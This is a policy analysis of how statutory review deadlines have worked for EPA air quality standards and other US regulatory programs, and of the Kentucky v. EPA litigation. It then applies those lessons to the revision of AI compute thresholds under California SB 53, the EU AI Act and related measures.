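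So the standards seem to have stayed reasonably current for a few years without a review deadline. By 1976 that was changing. The committee that advised EPA before CASAC existed was drafting a report calling for a complete revision of the science surveys. Oil companies and states were asking whether a few hours a year above the smog limit justified disruptive traffic controls. In August 1976 EPA staff decided to begin reviewing the standards, and that fall the agency gave its advisers a schedule that ran from August 1977 for smog to August 1979 for sulfur oxides and particulate matter.

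EPA missed these dates too. It had warned that publication might take up to 15 months longer, but the survey for sulfur oxides and particulate matter came out in August 1982, at least 21 months late even with that allowance.

Congress added the five-year review cycle in August 1977, a year after EPA had decided to start reviewing its standards. The deadline therefore didn't cause the first round of reviews, and it did little to speed them up. Only the smog review was finished by the first deadline, at the end of 1980. EPA had begun that review in September 1976, and the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, had obtained a court-ordered schedule for it. The review produced the ozone standard of February 1979, which weakened the limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million.

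Yeatman traces the Clean Air Act's many deadlines to a theory popular in the 1970s that industries had "captured" the agencies that regulated them. Congress responded by writing longer laws with more precise instructions and dates. This explains why Congress liked deadlines in general, but it doesn't fit the smog review very well, where the industry wanted EPA to act. The D.C. Circuit's explanation, that Congress wanted to keep standards from lagging behind the evidence, covers both cases.

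It is unclear how often EPA would have reviewed the standards after 1980 without the deadline. For the 18 reviews of primary standards that followed an earlier review or revision, the average gap between decisions was 10.8 years and the median was about 9. Comparing those gaps with the six years before 1977 would be misleading, because the standards were new then and the science had had little time to change. Congress also created CASAC in the same 1977 law, so any improvement could be due to the committee as much as to the deadline.

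### A duty without a date in the same law

The Clean Air Act offers a closer comparison, because it sets no date for revising the list of pollutants that need standards.

In 1970 a federal air pollution official gave a Senate committee a five-year schedule for surveying the science on 24 more substances, and the law's sponsors expected standards for at least five of them. When EPA issued its first standards in 1971, it had added only nitrogen oxides. Lead was among the first priorities on the schedule, but EPA decided in January 1971 to deal with it by limiting lead in gasoline. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued in 1975, and in March 1976 a court ordered EPA to list lead. EPA has not added a pollutant to the list since.

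The agency had reasons for this. Its managers thought air quality standards were slow and expensive, and that many of the substances came from a few kinds of factory that EPA could regulate directly. Cutting lead in gasoline was also a sensible way to protect people. But the contrast with the 27 reviews EPA has completed under the duty that has a deadline is still large.

A second comparison comes from toxic air pollutants, which EPA regulates at the source. The 1970 law let EPA decide which of them to regulate. By Bachmann's account, EPA had issued limits for seven by 1980: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides and arsenic. In 1990 Congress, impatient with this pace, listed 189 pollutants itself and set deadlines for regulating them. EPA then wrote standards for 174 categories of polluters. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that EPA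 had finished the standards for large sources about four years late.

EPA did far more work under the 1990 deadlines, though late, than it had done in the two decades without them. But in 1990 Congress also changed the basis for these limits from health risk to what pollution controls could achieve, which made standards easier to write and defend. Congress chose the pollutants too, so EPA no longer had to justify regulating each one. The deadlines probably helped, but these changes may have mattered more.

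### Workplace limits from 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets legal limits on the chemicals that US workers breathe. It adopted most of them from existing standards in about 1971, and no law requires it to review them on a schedule.

OSHA tried to catch up in 1989 with a single rule covering 428 substances, which tightened many old limits and added new ones. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992. The judges held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that workers faced a significant risk at the existing limit and that the new limit was feasible for industry. The old limits came back into force, and OSHA has since had to replace them slowly, one substance or small group at a time.

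A review deadline wouldn't have removed that burden of proof. OSHA might have done even worse at meeting a five-year deadline for hundreds of chemicals than EPA has done for six pollutants. The workplace limits therefore show how old standards can get when nobody has to review them, but not how much newer a deadline would have kept them.

The lack of a deadline did make OSHA harder to sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that courts dismiss suits to force an agency to write a rule when the law leaves that choice to the agency. Even if the law requires a rule, a plaintiff has to prove that the delay is unreasonable when the law sets no deadline.

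*Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), a study for the R Street Institute think tank, describes how lawsuits led OSHA to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic metal compound used in dyes and anti-corrosion products. A union and the advocacy group Public Citizen asked OSHA for an emergency limit in July 1993. OSHA refused but agreed to start work on a permanent one. The petitioners sued in 1997 and lost because they couldn't show that the delay was already unreasonable. Public Citizen sued again in 2002 with another union and won. The two sides then agreed on a timetable, and OSHA issued the rule on schedule in February 2006.

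The suit against EPA over the lead standard was simpler, because the agency admitted missing its deadline. In both cases the agency finished within about four and a half years of the successful suit, but the chromium petitioners had already needed nine years and one failed suit to get to that point. The lead standard had been overdue for two decades before anyone sued, so a deadline is an advantage only if someone sues to enforce it.

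### Drinking water: punctual reviews, few changes

Since 1996 the Safe Drinking Water Act has required EPA to review each of its drinking water regulations at least every six years. EPA has been much more punctual with these reviews than with those of its air quality standards. It finished the first three rounds in July 2003, March 2010 and January 2017, each less than a year late.

The reviews led to few revisions. EPA looked at 69 regulations in the first round and picked one as a candidate for revision. It picked four of 71 in the second round and eight of 76 in the third. Revising a candidate requires a new rule, which can take many years. For example, EPA picked its rule on coliform bacteria in 2003 and published the revised version in 2013.

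EPA is more punctual with its drinking water reviews than with its air quality reviews, partly because it has less to finish on time. It must complete an air quality review and any revision of the standard by the same date. A drinking water review is complete once EPA has decided which regulations deserve more work, and the agency revises them later on no fixed timetable. If air quality reviews worked the same way, EPA could have counted its review of lead as finished in 1986, when it surveyed the science.

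A low rate of change doesn't prove that the drinking water limits are out of date. Many may still be right, as EPA concluded, and the law lets the agency consider costs and treatment technology when it sets them. But the program shows why a review duty shouldn't be judged only by whether the reviews happen on time.

### What researchers have found about deadlines

The main study of deadlines across the US government is Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008). It compares rules with and without deadlines from 1978 to 2003, using the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in progress. Agencies acted faster when they had a deadline, but Gersen and O'Connell called the effect "modest".

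*Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu 2025) cites figures from their study showing that about 8% of rulemakings had a statutory deadline. Agencies finished those rules an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant rules. EPA's reviews of primary air quality standards were an average of 6.2 years late, which is unusually late even among rules with deadlines.

In a later study using the same government list, Atherley found that agencies met 47.4% of 2,684 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014. They met nearly 80% of court-set deadlines, and EPA's air office met 90% of its 179 court-set deadlines. The higher rate for court-set deadlines fits the history of the air quality suits, but these figures probably overstate how often agencies meet a judge's first date, because Atherley used only the latest entry for each rule, which may show a date the court had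 already extended. In the four contested air quality cases, EPA met the original date only once.

The study also found that EPA met 64.5% of its statutory deadlines, more than any other large agency. This is hard to reconcile with other counts, including Yeatman's finding that EPA missed 84% of its Clean Air Act deadlines. Audits that start from the text of a law are more reliable than Atherley's study, which relied on due dates that agencies reported themselves and had to leave out more than a third of the deadlines because the records were unclear.

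One such audit, GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2005), covers the parts of the 1990 amendments on air quality standards, toxic pollutants and acid rain. GAO checked a list of 452 required actions with EPA officials and recorded which ones EPA had finished by April 2005.

| | With a deadline | Without a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on time | 37 | – |
| Finished up to two years late | 162 | – |
| Finished more than two years late | 94 | – |
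| Finished, no date to meet | – | 111 |
| Not finished | 45 | 3 |
| Total | 338 | 114 |

EPA met only 11% of its deadlines, but it had finished 87% of the actions with deadlines and 97% of those without. This difference doesn't show that deadlines slowed EPA down, because the two groups involved different work. Two-thirds of the actions with deadlines concerned toxic pollutants, where EPA had to write standards for many different industries. Most of the actions without deadlines belonged to the air quality part of the law, which included simpler jobs such as publishing reports on pollution trends. GAO also counted each action as one item, however much work it took.

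The unfinished work included 19 overdue reviews of whether existing standards for toxic pollutants protected the public well enough. EPA had to complete each review within eight years of setting the standard, but did not finish the first one until March 2005. The agency had put most of its effort into writing the standards and left the reviews for later.

Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, tested whether deadlines affected an agency's chance of finishing a proposed rule and the accuracy of its predicted finishing date. According to Atherley, they concluded that deadlines can increase delay, because agencies with a deadline announce target dates that are too optimistic. This delay is measured against the agency's own forecast, so the conclusion is compatible with Gersen and O'Connell's finding that deadlines make agencies somewhat faster.

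### Congress doesn't hand out deadlines at random

All these comparisons have the same weakness. Congress chooses which rules get deadlines, and its reasons also affect how long the rules take.

Some of those reasons make deadlines look less effective than they are. Gersen and O'Connell found that Congress tends to set deadlines for more important rules, which usually take longer. If a hard rule with a deadline takes as long as an easy rule without one, the deadline may have saved a lot of time.

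MacDonald and McGrath (2019), in *A Race for the Regs*, examined laws passed from 1995 to 2014 and found that Congress is more likely to set deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the presidency. Lawmakers then want agencies to finish before the next election can change who is in charge. Agencies also finish rules faster under such governments, so some of the speed attributed to deadlines may come from political support. MacDonald and McGrath still found that deadlines sped agencies up further.

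This political effect may be weaker for a review that recurs every five years. The members of Congress who voted for the air quality review cycle in 1977 had no say over how EPA conducted the lead review in 2008. Most of the research also concerns rules that an agency must write once, soon after a law passes, so its results may not apply to repeated reviews.

The studies also measure speed and completion, but not whether a rule still matches the evidence ten years later, which is what matters for a standard meant to stay current. Nobody seems to have compared the gap between expert advice and the legal limit across programs with and without review deadlines.

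### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Critics argue that deadlines make agencies cut corners. Porat's *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations* reviews several studies that support them. Carpenter and Grimmer found that the Food and Drug Administration reviewed drugs faster when it had a deadline, but was more likely to approve drugs it shouldn't have. Shapiro and Morrall scored the quality of about a decade of EPA's economic analyses and found that they were better when EPA and the White House had more time. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies with deadlines more often issued "interim final" rules, which take effect before the public has commented.

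EPA has also rushed some air quality decisions. In the 2020 ozone review, it put off addressing many of CASAC's larger comments to meet the deadline. It set the 1971 standards in even more of a hurry and barely explained how it had chosen the numbers. In the copper company's case, the court sent the sulfur dioxide limit back to EPA because it couldn't tell what the limit was based on.

Yet the academy's panels found in 1974 that the evidence still supported the 1971 standards, and EPA has never changed the health-based limits for carbon monoxide. Careful explanation makes a standard easier to check and defend, but the limits set in a hurry mostly held up for at least a few years. The drug approvals are also an imperfect comparison. An agency that approves an unsafe drug exposes people to a new danger, while one that hurries an air quality review can keep the old limit and review it again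 in five years. The more serious risk is that it keeps a limit that a slower review would have tightened.

### Do deadlines pull staff from more important work?

An agency usually has to delay other work to meet a deadline, because the deadline doesn't come with more staff. For example, 15 EPA rules on fumes from products such as household cleaners and pesticides had their own deadlines, but EPA told GAO that it had left them unfinished because it had given priority to toxic pollutants.

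Yeatman points out that air quality deadlines also lead to more deadlines. If EPA revises all six standards in a five-year period, each of the 50 states has to submit a plan for each standard, and EPA has to rule on each of the 300 plans by a deadline. Congress can also set dates that no agency could meet. According to Wu, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, required regulators to write more than 400 rules within a year, and by May 2023 they had written only 224.

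This is the best argument against deadlines, and it also applies to penalties for missing them. Wu argues that penalties work best against an agency that is avoiding its duties. If the agency is short of staff, a penalty mostly moves the delay to other work. It is hard to tell which problem delays air quality reviews, since EPA has shown that it can finish one in two and a half years but has rarely done so.

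Critics add that deadlines let litigants choose an agency's priorities, the complaint behind the "sue and settle" dispute. Abbott, whose work Porat summarizes, argued that an agency under a court deadline will focus on the issue in the lawsuit and neglect others. But litigants also shaped priorities where there was no deadline. Environmentalists forced EPA to list lead in 1976, and unions and Public Citizen forced OSHA to finish the chromium rule. Removing deadlines would make such suits slower and harder to win, which would favor plaintiffs with the money and patience to litigate for years.

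Yeatman suggests that Congress could instead let EPA set its own deadlines, with or without advice from lawmakers. EPA could then schedule reviews to fit the staff it has and put the most harmful pollutants first. EPA did something similar in its 1976 schedule, where it chose the order and dates of the reviews, but it still fell behind.

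## Would a longer cycle or quick partial revisions work better?

A ten-year cycle would probably leave air quality standards older, because EPA could miss a ten-year deadline just as it misses the five-year one. Quick partial revisions look more promising, though EPA has completed only one, which lowered the annual PM2.5 limit in 2024. The D.C. Circuit upheld that revision in June 2026 in *Kentucky v. EPA*. But EPA has no deadline for making partial revisions, and a later administration could use one to loosen a limit.

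### The CLEAR Act

The CLEAR Act (H.R. 4218), a US House bill, would require reviews every ten years instead of every five and let EPA consider whether areas could meet a limit. A House committee advanced it 27 to 23 in January 2026. It hadn't become law by late August, when business groups cited the five-year rule to the Supreme Court as current law.

Supporters of a longer cycle argue that states are still carrying out one standard when the next arrives. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asks the Supreme Court to hear the PM2.5 case, makes the same complaint about off-cycle revisions, saying that states may have to reassess which areas meet the standard, rewrite their pollution limits and redirect staff before they have finished the previous round.

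The legal timetable leaves little slack. After EPA changes a limit, states have a year to propose which areas meet it. EPA has two years from the change to decide, or three if it extends the deadline. For particulate matter, states then have 18 months to submit plans for the areas that fail. Those plans are due three and a half to four and a half years after the change, and a five-year review finished on time could change the limit again six to 18 months later.

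The 2024 limit shows how bad the overlap could get. A court has ordered EPA to decide by February 2027 which areas fail to meet it, so the states' plans will be due around August 2028. If EPA had finished its thorough review of particulate matter on time in December 2025 and changed the limit again, states would have had to start over before EPA had said which areas failed the 2024 limit.

This work is expensive. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, filed for 25 states and a Texas environmental agency, says that states spent millions of dollars and thousands of staff hours just to propose which areas met the 2024 limit. A new limit also applies immediately to permits for major new plants, including applications already under way. The business groups cite a company spending $20 million to redesign the smokestacks on its paper machines.

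So far, though, EPA's lateness has usually given states more time than the law provides. EPA set the annual PM2.5 limit in 1997 and lowered it in 2013 and 2024. It changed the ozone limit in 1997, 2008 and 2015. Only one of the four gaps between these limits, the ozone gap from 2008 to 2015, was shorter than ten years.

Also, a review burdens states only when it changes a limit, and EPA kept the existing standard in 15 of its 27 completed reviews. Congress could help states more directly by giving them more time to carry out a new limit, without changing the review date.

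### A three-year delay under each cycle

Opponents reply that EPA may miss a ten-year deadline too. Suppose EPA makes a decision on a standard today and finishes every later review three years late. The table compares the two cycles.

| | Five-year cycle | Ten-year cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the standard at the next decision, if on time | 5 years | 10 years |
| Age at the next decision, if three years late | 8 years | 13 years |
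| Average age over the cycle, if three years late | 4 years | 6.5 years |
| Age of the newest research behind it, just before the next decision | 11 years | 16 years |

"Age" means the time since EPA last decided to keep or change the standard. The last row includes the three-year delay and assumes that the newest research was three years old when EPA decided, as it was for particulate matter in 2020.

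A ten-year deadline that EPA always met would keep standards more up to date than a five-year deadline only if EPA would miss the five-year deadline by more than five years. EPA has often been that late, and the average gap between its decisions on primary standards is 10.8 years. But the reviews of primary standards that it finished from 2013 to 2020 were only 2.4 years late on average.

A ten-year cycle would halve the number of reviews EPA has to do, which might make it more punctual. From 1981 to 2025, it would have had to complete about 27 reviews of primary standards instead of 54. It completed 22, roughly four-fifths of the smaller number. If the main problem is a shortage of staff, EPA might come close to keeping a ten-year cycle.

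Late starts are harder to fix with a longer cycle. If EPA starts a review only when the deadline is close, as it did for nitrogen dioxide, it will miss a ten-year deadline too.

A longer cycle also postpones enforcement, because nobody can sue over a missed deadline until EPA has missed it. After residents and an environmental group sued over the lead review, EPA took nearly four and a half years to finish it. At that pace, if someone sued the day after a missed deadline, EPA's decision would come more than nine years after its previous one under the current law and more than 14 years after under the bill.

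### Attainability

The bill's other change could affect the limits more than their timing. EPA currently can't set a weaker limit on the grounds that some areas would struggle to meet it. The D.C. Circuit explained in 2019, and repeated in 2026, that Congress expected some states to fall short. Congress therefore let EPA relax enforcement case by case instead of weakening the national standard.

The argument for considering attainability is strongest for PM2.5, because much of it comes from sources that states can't easily control. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, EPA found in 2022 that wildland fires produced 44% of PM2.5. The business groups say road dust, farming and wood stoves also contribute.

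But people use a limit to judge how much pollution is safe, and wildfire smoke is no safer because a state couldn't prevent it. If EPA could weaken a limit because some smoke is unavoidable, the standard might meet the new legal test for being current but protect people less than the health evidence supports. Relaxing enforcement in areas with unavoidable smoke avoids that problem.

### What the court decided in *Kentucky v. EPA*

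The parties in *Kentucky v. EPA* disputed how much science EPA has to review before an off-cycle revision. For the 2024 limit, EPA had written only a supplement to its earlier science assessment.

Industry groups and the states that supported them argued that every revision needs a thorough review. They said the second sentence of section 109(d)(1), which lets EPA act "earlier or more frequently than required under this paragraph", changes only the timing. They argued that "review" in that sentence means the thorough review described in the first sentence, and that "under this paragraph" refers to that requirement.

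EPA defended the 2024 limit in its briefs and at oral argument in December 2024, but switched sides in November 2025. The Department of Justice, which represents EPA in court, then argued that the agency "lacks statutory authority to revise standards absent a thorough review".

The judges unanimously rejected this reading. They began with section 109(b), which dates from 1970 and says that a standard "may be revised in the same manner as promulgated", so EPA could already revise a standard at any time before Congress added the five-year review in 1977. The D.C. Circuit saw that review as an "action-forcing device" and found no evidence that Congress also meant to limit EPA's existing power.

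On this view, the second sentence of section 109(d)(1) only confirms that EPA doesn't have to wait five years. That sentence also leaves out the word "thorough", and the judges presumed that Congress did this on purpose. They noted that another part of the Act requires EPA to update its surveys of the science "from time to time", without mentioning a thorough review.

The court also reasoned that EPA couldn't respond promptly to new science if it had to do a full review each time it wanted to change one limit. At the hearing, industry's lawyer suggested a narrower rule, under which EPA would thoroughly review only the science behind the limit it wanted to change. The judges thought even this would cause needless delay, because EPA would have to spend time on studies unlikely to affect the result. Anyone who thinks EPA has overlooked an important study can say so in public comments. The industry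 groups had done that in this case but dropped the point on appeal.

The challengers also argued that EPA should weigh costs when deciding whether to begin an optional revision, though they accepted that it must ignore costs when choosing the limit. The court answered that considering costs at either stage would have the same forbidden effect.

### The petitions to the Supreme Court

The business groups and the states each petitioned the Supreme Court in August 2026, raising the same two issues, thorough review and costs. In late November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending.

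The petitions challenge the court's use of section 109(b). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the words "in the same manner" only require EPA to follow the usual notice-and-comment procedure and give it no power to revise. The petitions also object that one of the judges proposed the section 109(b) theory at the hearing. Courts are supposed to judge an agency's action by the reasons the agency gave, and EPA says it never relied on section 109(b) alone. The D.C. Circuit replied that this rule doesn't apply to questions about what a statute means, and that EPA had in any case cited section 109(b) when it answered public comments.

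The business groups also object to the court's point about missing words. The second sentence of section 109(d)(1) mentions revising the science surveys and issuing new standards, but not revising existing standards. If every omission were deliberate, they say, EPA couldn't revise a standard early at all. The court found EPA's power to do so in section 109(b), not in that sentence, so the objection matters only if the court was wrong about section 109(b).

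Both sets of petitioners doubt that EPA needs to move quickly. The business groups point out that a new limit takes years to carry out anyway, and that EPA has emergency powers to stop a polluter who poses an immediate danger. But slow implementation is also a reason to start sooner. The emergency powers are a poor substitute for a national limit because they work against particular sources, while an annual limit protects people from years of exposure to pollution from many sources at once.

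The states argue more convincingly that the new evidence in 2024 didn't justify an urgent response. They say EPA mostly gave less weight to uncertainties it had already known about in 2020. EPA's own figures partly support this, since most of the drop from 12 to 9 came from a change of method. But all of EPA's science advisers had agreed by 2022 that 12 was too high, so EPA still had good reason not to wait for the next full review.

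The federal government has filed a brief supporting the petitioners, as have Andrew Wheeler, who kept the limit at 12 as EPA Administrator in 2020, and a group of members of Congress led by Brent Guthrie. No other appeals court can hear challenges to national air standards, so the Supreme Court has no reason to wait for a disagreement between courts.

If the petitioners win on the first issue, EPA could still revise a standard early, but only after a thorough review. Recent full reviews have taken between two and a half and seven years, so a revision meant to come before the five-year deadline would often come after it.

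### How quick is a quick revision?

The 2024 revision wasn't especially quick. EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the PM2.5 limit and published a new one 33 months later. That was much faster than the six-year review before it, but slightly slower than the full ozone review of 2020, which took 30 months.

EPA saved time on the science, finishing the supplement in 11 months, compared with 42 months for the latest full assessment of lead. It spent most of the other 22 months writing a proposal, taking comments and preparing the final rule. The law requires those steps for any revision, so a narrower scientific review can't remove them.

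EPA has also rarely used this power. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce counts only two earlier attempts, both reconsiderations of the ozone standard, which ended in 2011 and 2023 without a new limit. The White House stopped the first, citing "regulatory costs and burdens".

Three attempts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the two failures show the weakness of an optional power. Under section 109(d)(1), the Administrator "may" act early, so nobody can bring a deadline suit when the Administrator doesn't.

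Quick revisions may also delay the full reviews, because the same offices do both. In the years when EPA reconsidered PM2.5 and ozone, it finished no thorough review of a primary standard. Industry told the court that quick revisions would undermine the five-year cycle, but the judges didn't see how, since the duty to do full reviews remains.

### Loosening a limit the same way

The Kentucky Attorney General warns that one Administrator can now "quickly reverse another Administrator's decision based on a new judgment alone". The states objected to a stricter limit, but the same power would let EPA adopt a looser one. The current Administrator could propose raising the annual PM2.5 limit back to 12 µg/m³ based on a short supplement.

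EPA told the court twice that it intended to write a new rule to replace the limit, but in November 2025 it called any future rule "irrelevant" and asked the judges to strike down the limit instead. Vargas sees this as part of a wider effort by the administration to avoid the public comment process, and notes that EPA could still start a new rulemaking.

If it did, EPA would still have to conclude that 12 protects public health with an adequate margin of safety, and it couldn't justify the change by the money it would save. Reaching that conclusion would be difficult after all of its advisers rejected 12 in 2022. EPA might find 10 or 11 easier to defend, because a minority of the advisers supported that range and the court said that 9 wasn't the only reasonable choice.

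EPA would also have to give a reasoned explanation for changing course. For the 2024 limit, the D.C. Circuit checked that the Administrator had acknowledged the earlier decision and explained why the evidence now supported a different number. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the court has never struck down a tighter primary standard because the evidence didn't support it, though it has rejected a decision to leave a standard unchanged. That gives some hope that it would examine a looser one closely.

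But court review is slow. The business groups cite earlier challenges to air standards that took two and a half to five years, so a looser limit could stay in force for most of a presidential term before a court ruled on it. A case can also stall. Several groups sued over the 2020 decision to keep the PM2.5 limit at 12, but the court put their case on hold nine times at EPA's request and still hadn't ruled more than five years later.

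CASAC's published advice is another check. For PM2.5, EPA would have to explain why it disagreed with the committee's 2022 recommendations. But the Administrator appointed an entirely new committee in March 2026 and could ask it for fresh advice first.

The Clean Air Act also has an "anti-backsliding" rule. If EPA relaxes a limit after certain steps to implement it, areas that hadn't met the old limit must keep pollution controls at least as strict as before. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce worries that this could lock in a hasty decision to tighten a limit, even if a later thorough review found the decision mistaken. The rule also usefully protects people in the most polluted areas from a hasty decision to loosen a limit. But it doesn't stop EPA from changing the national limit, and it doesn't protect areas that already met the old one.

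A thorough review would be the best check on a quick revision, whether it tightened or loosened the limit, because EPA would have to consider all the evidence and not just the studies it had selected. When EPA tightened the PM2.5 limit in 2024, it said it had considered the newest studies only provisionally and would assess them fully in the next regular review, which is now overdue.

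## Which AI laws require thresholds to be revised, and who could enforce the dates?

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both direct officials to keep an AI threshold up to date, but neither requires a new number by a fixed date. California sets a yearly deadline, starting on January 1, 2027, but only for recommendations, which nobody has to follow. The EU requires the European Commission, its executive body, to change the number, but only "when necessary". The Clean Air Act is stricter than both because it gives EPA a single deadline for finishing its review and making any revision it finds appropriate.

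New York's RAISE Act gives a state office general power to write rules. Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department in 2023 to replace an interim threshold, but President Trump revoked the order before the department did so. The table gives the terms of each as of December 2026, or January 2025 for the federal order.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | New York RAISE Act | Executive Order 14110 |
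|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations (interim) |
| Who acts | Department of Technology | European Commission | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Commerce Department |
| Verb | "shall assess", "shall make recommendations" | "shall adopt" acts to amend, "when necessary" | Authorized to adopt rules as needed | "shall define", then "update as needed" |
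| Fixed date | January 1, 2027, then yearly | None | None for the rules | None |
| What the duty ends in | A report | A changed number | Rules carrying out the Act | A new definition |
| Who could sue over lateness | Probably any citizen | EU governments and institutions; others with difficulty | Probably nobody | Nobody |
| What applies meanwhile | The existing threshold | The existing threshold | The existing threshold | The interim threshold |

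### California: a yearly report

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and any later fine-tuning. Every developer must publish a short report when it releases such a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

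The revision clause is section 22757.14, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the department "shall assess" recent evidence and "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" the law's main definitions, including the 10^26 figure and the revenue test. It then reports to the Legislature, which alone can change the numbers.

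Under the clause, the definition of a frontier model should cover models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a rough test of whether the threshold is current. But the department must also consider how simple the definition is to apply, whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it, and whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover its model. It must also follow any federal definition that suits the law's purposes. A compute threshold does well on most of these points even when it no longer identifies the most advanced models, so the department could reasonably recommend keeping a threshold it knows is somewhat outdated.

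An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring a state agency to "issue regulations" updating the definition of a covered model, also by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's summary. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025, as Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) recounts. SB 53 has the same yearly date but requires only advice. The California Assembly's committee analysis of SB 53 described an even weaker role, in which the department "may offer guidance" to legislators, but the final text makes the advice mandatory.

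A good argument for leaving the decision to legislators is that the threshold determines which companies have legal duties, and voters can hold legislators responsible for that choice. The report also suits the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by the AI policy research group GovAI, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy.

A report may change very little, though. California's duty is more like EPA's drinking water reviews than its air quality reviews. The drinking water reviews were nearly on time but led to few revisions. The department will probably meet its deadline easily because it only has to write a report, but meeting the deadline would be little indication of whether the threshold will change.

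Even a quick change to the threshold would take a year. If the department recommended a new threshold on January 1, 2027 and the Legislature passed an ordinary bill that year, the bill would take effect on January 1, 2028, the day the second report is due. By then the public comments would be at least 19 months old, because the department stopped accepting them at the end of May 2026. This process would still be much faster than an air quality review.

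### Will California's first report be on time?

The department has started by asking for views on each of the three definitions through an online form. It also offered information sessions on how to respond and told contributors that it might publish their answers under their names.

California's public tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date for every year through 2039. In August 2026 it showed no filing for the first report, which wasn't due for another four months. Whether the department collects new evidence for the second and third reports will better show how seriously the state takes the yearly cycle.

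The first report may also arrive while California is considering larger changes. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight".

SB 53 requires the department to carry out a review every year but sets no penalty if it is late. By contrast, the state Attorney General can seek a civil penalty against a large developer that doesn't review its own risk plan at least once a year.

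Under general California law, someone could still ask a judge for a writ of mandate, an order that makes an official perform a legal duty. Ordinary citizens can request one when the duty is owed to the public. A fixed date and the word "shall" make this duty fairly easy to enforce. But a successful lawsuit would produce only a report, and as with EPA, a judge couldn't dictate its conclusion. Nor could any court make the Legislature act on it.

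That leaves few people with a reason to sue. A safety group that wants a lower threshold, or a developer that wants a higher one, can publish its own analysis and lobby legislators directly. Environmental groups sued over late air reviews because those reviews led to an EPA decision that could bind every state.

### The EU: a changed number, but no date

The EU AI Act's threshold is a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and so classes it as a model with systemic risk. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

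Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to "reflect the state of the art" (*Article 51, EU AI Act*). Delegated acts let the Commission change certain details of a law without a new law. This duty is stronger than California's in one respect, because it results in a new threshold. But the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and it has no deadline for deciding.

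EPA's duty to update its list of pollutants has the same gap, and the agency hasn't added one since 1976.

Article 51(3) also doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, so people who agree that it is out of date could still want opposite changes. It lists "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change it. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes large training runs cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold, and the Commission would raise it if it wanted to cover only the leading models.

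Article 112 of the Act does set dates for periodic reviews, but none is specifically for the threshold. Every year the Commission must consider whether to change the lists of banned AI practices and high-risk uses. By August 2, 2028, it must report on several other parts of the Act, such as supervision and the transparency rules. The threshold is covered only by the general evaluation of the whole Act, due by August 2, 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission could complete that evaluation without discussing the 10^25 threshold.

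### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments left Articles 51 and 112 as they were. They did restate the terms on which the Commission holds its power to change the threshold:

- The power lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, and renews itself unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects.
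- The Commission must report on the power at least nine months before the five years end, or by about November 2028.
- Parliament or the Council can block a new threshold within three months of receiving it, and can extend that period by another three.

A new threshold could take effect within three to six months of the Commission adopting it, whereas EPA needs much longer for even a narrow revision.

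The EU's legislators could have set a deadline for delegated acts under Article 51(3), but they didn't. In the same 2026 regulation, they required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by August 2, 2027 on a different subject, the overlap between the AI Act and product safety laws.

### Three attempts to get an answer on 10^25

The Commission has been considering an update since at least the summer of 2025. That July, it planned to brief national governments in September, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, also favored a revision.

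*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for identifying systemic risk. Two months later, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), the Commission still hadn't committed to a new number, and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months. The Omnibus that followed in July kept the threshold at 10^25.

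This looks much like EPA's late starts. The Commission has the power to act alone, and governments and experts have asked it to, but it faces no consequence if it waits.

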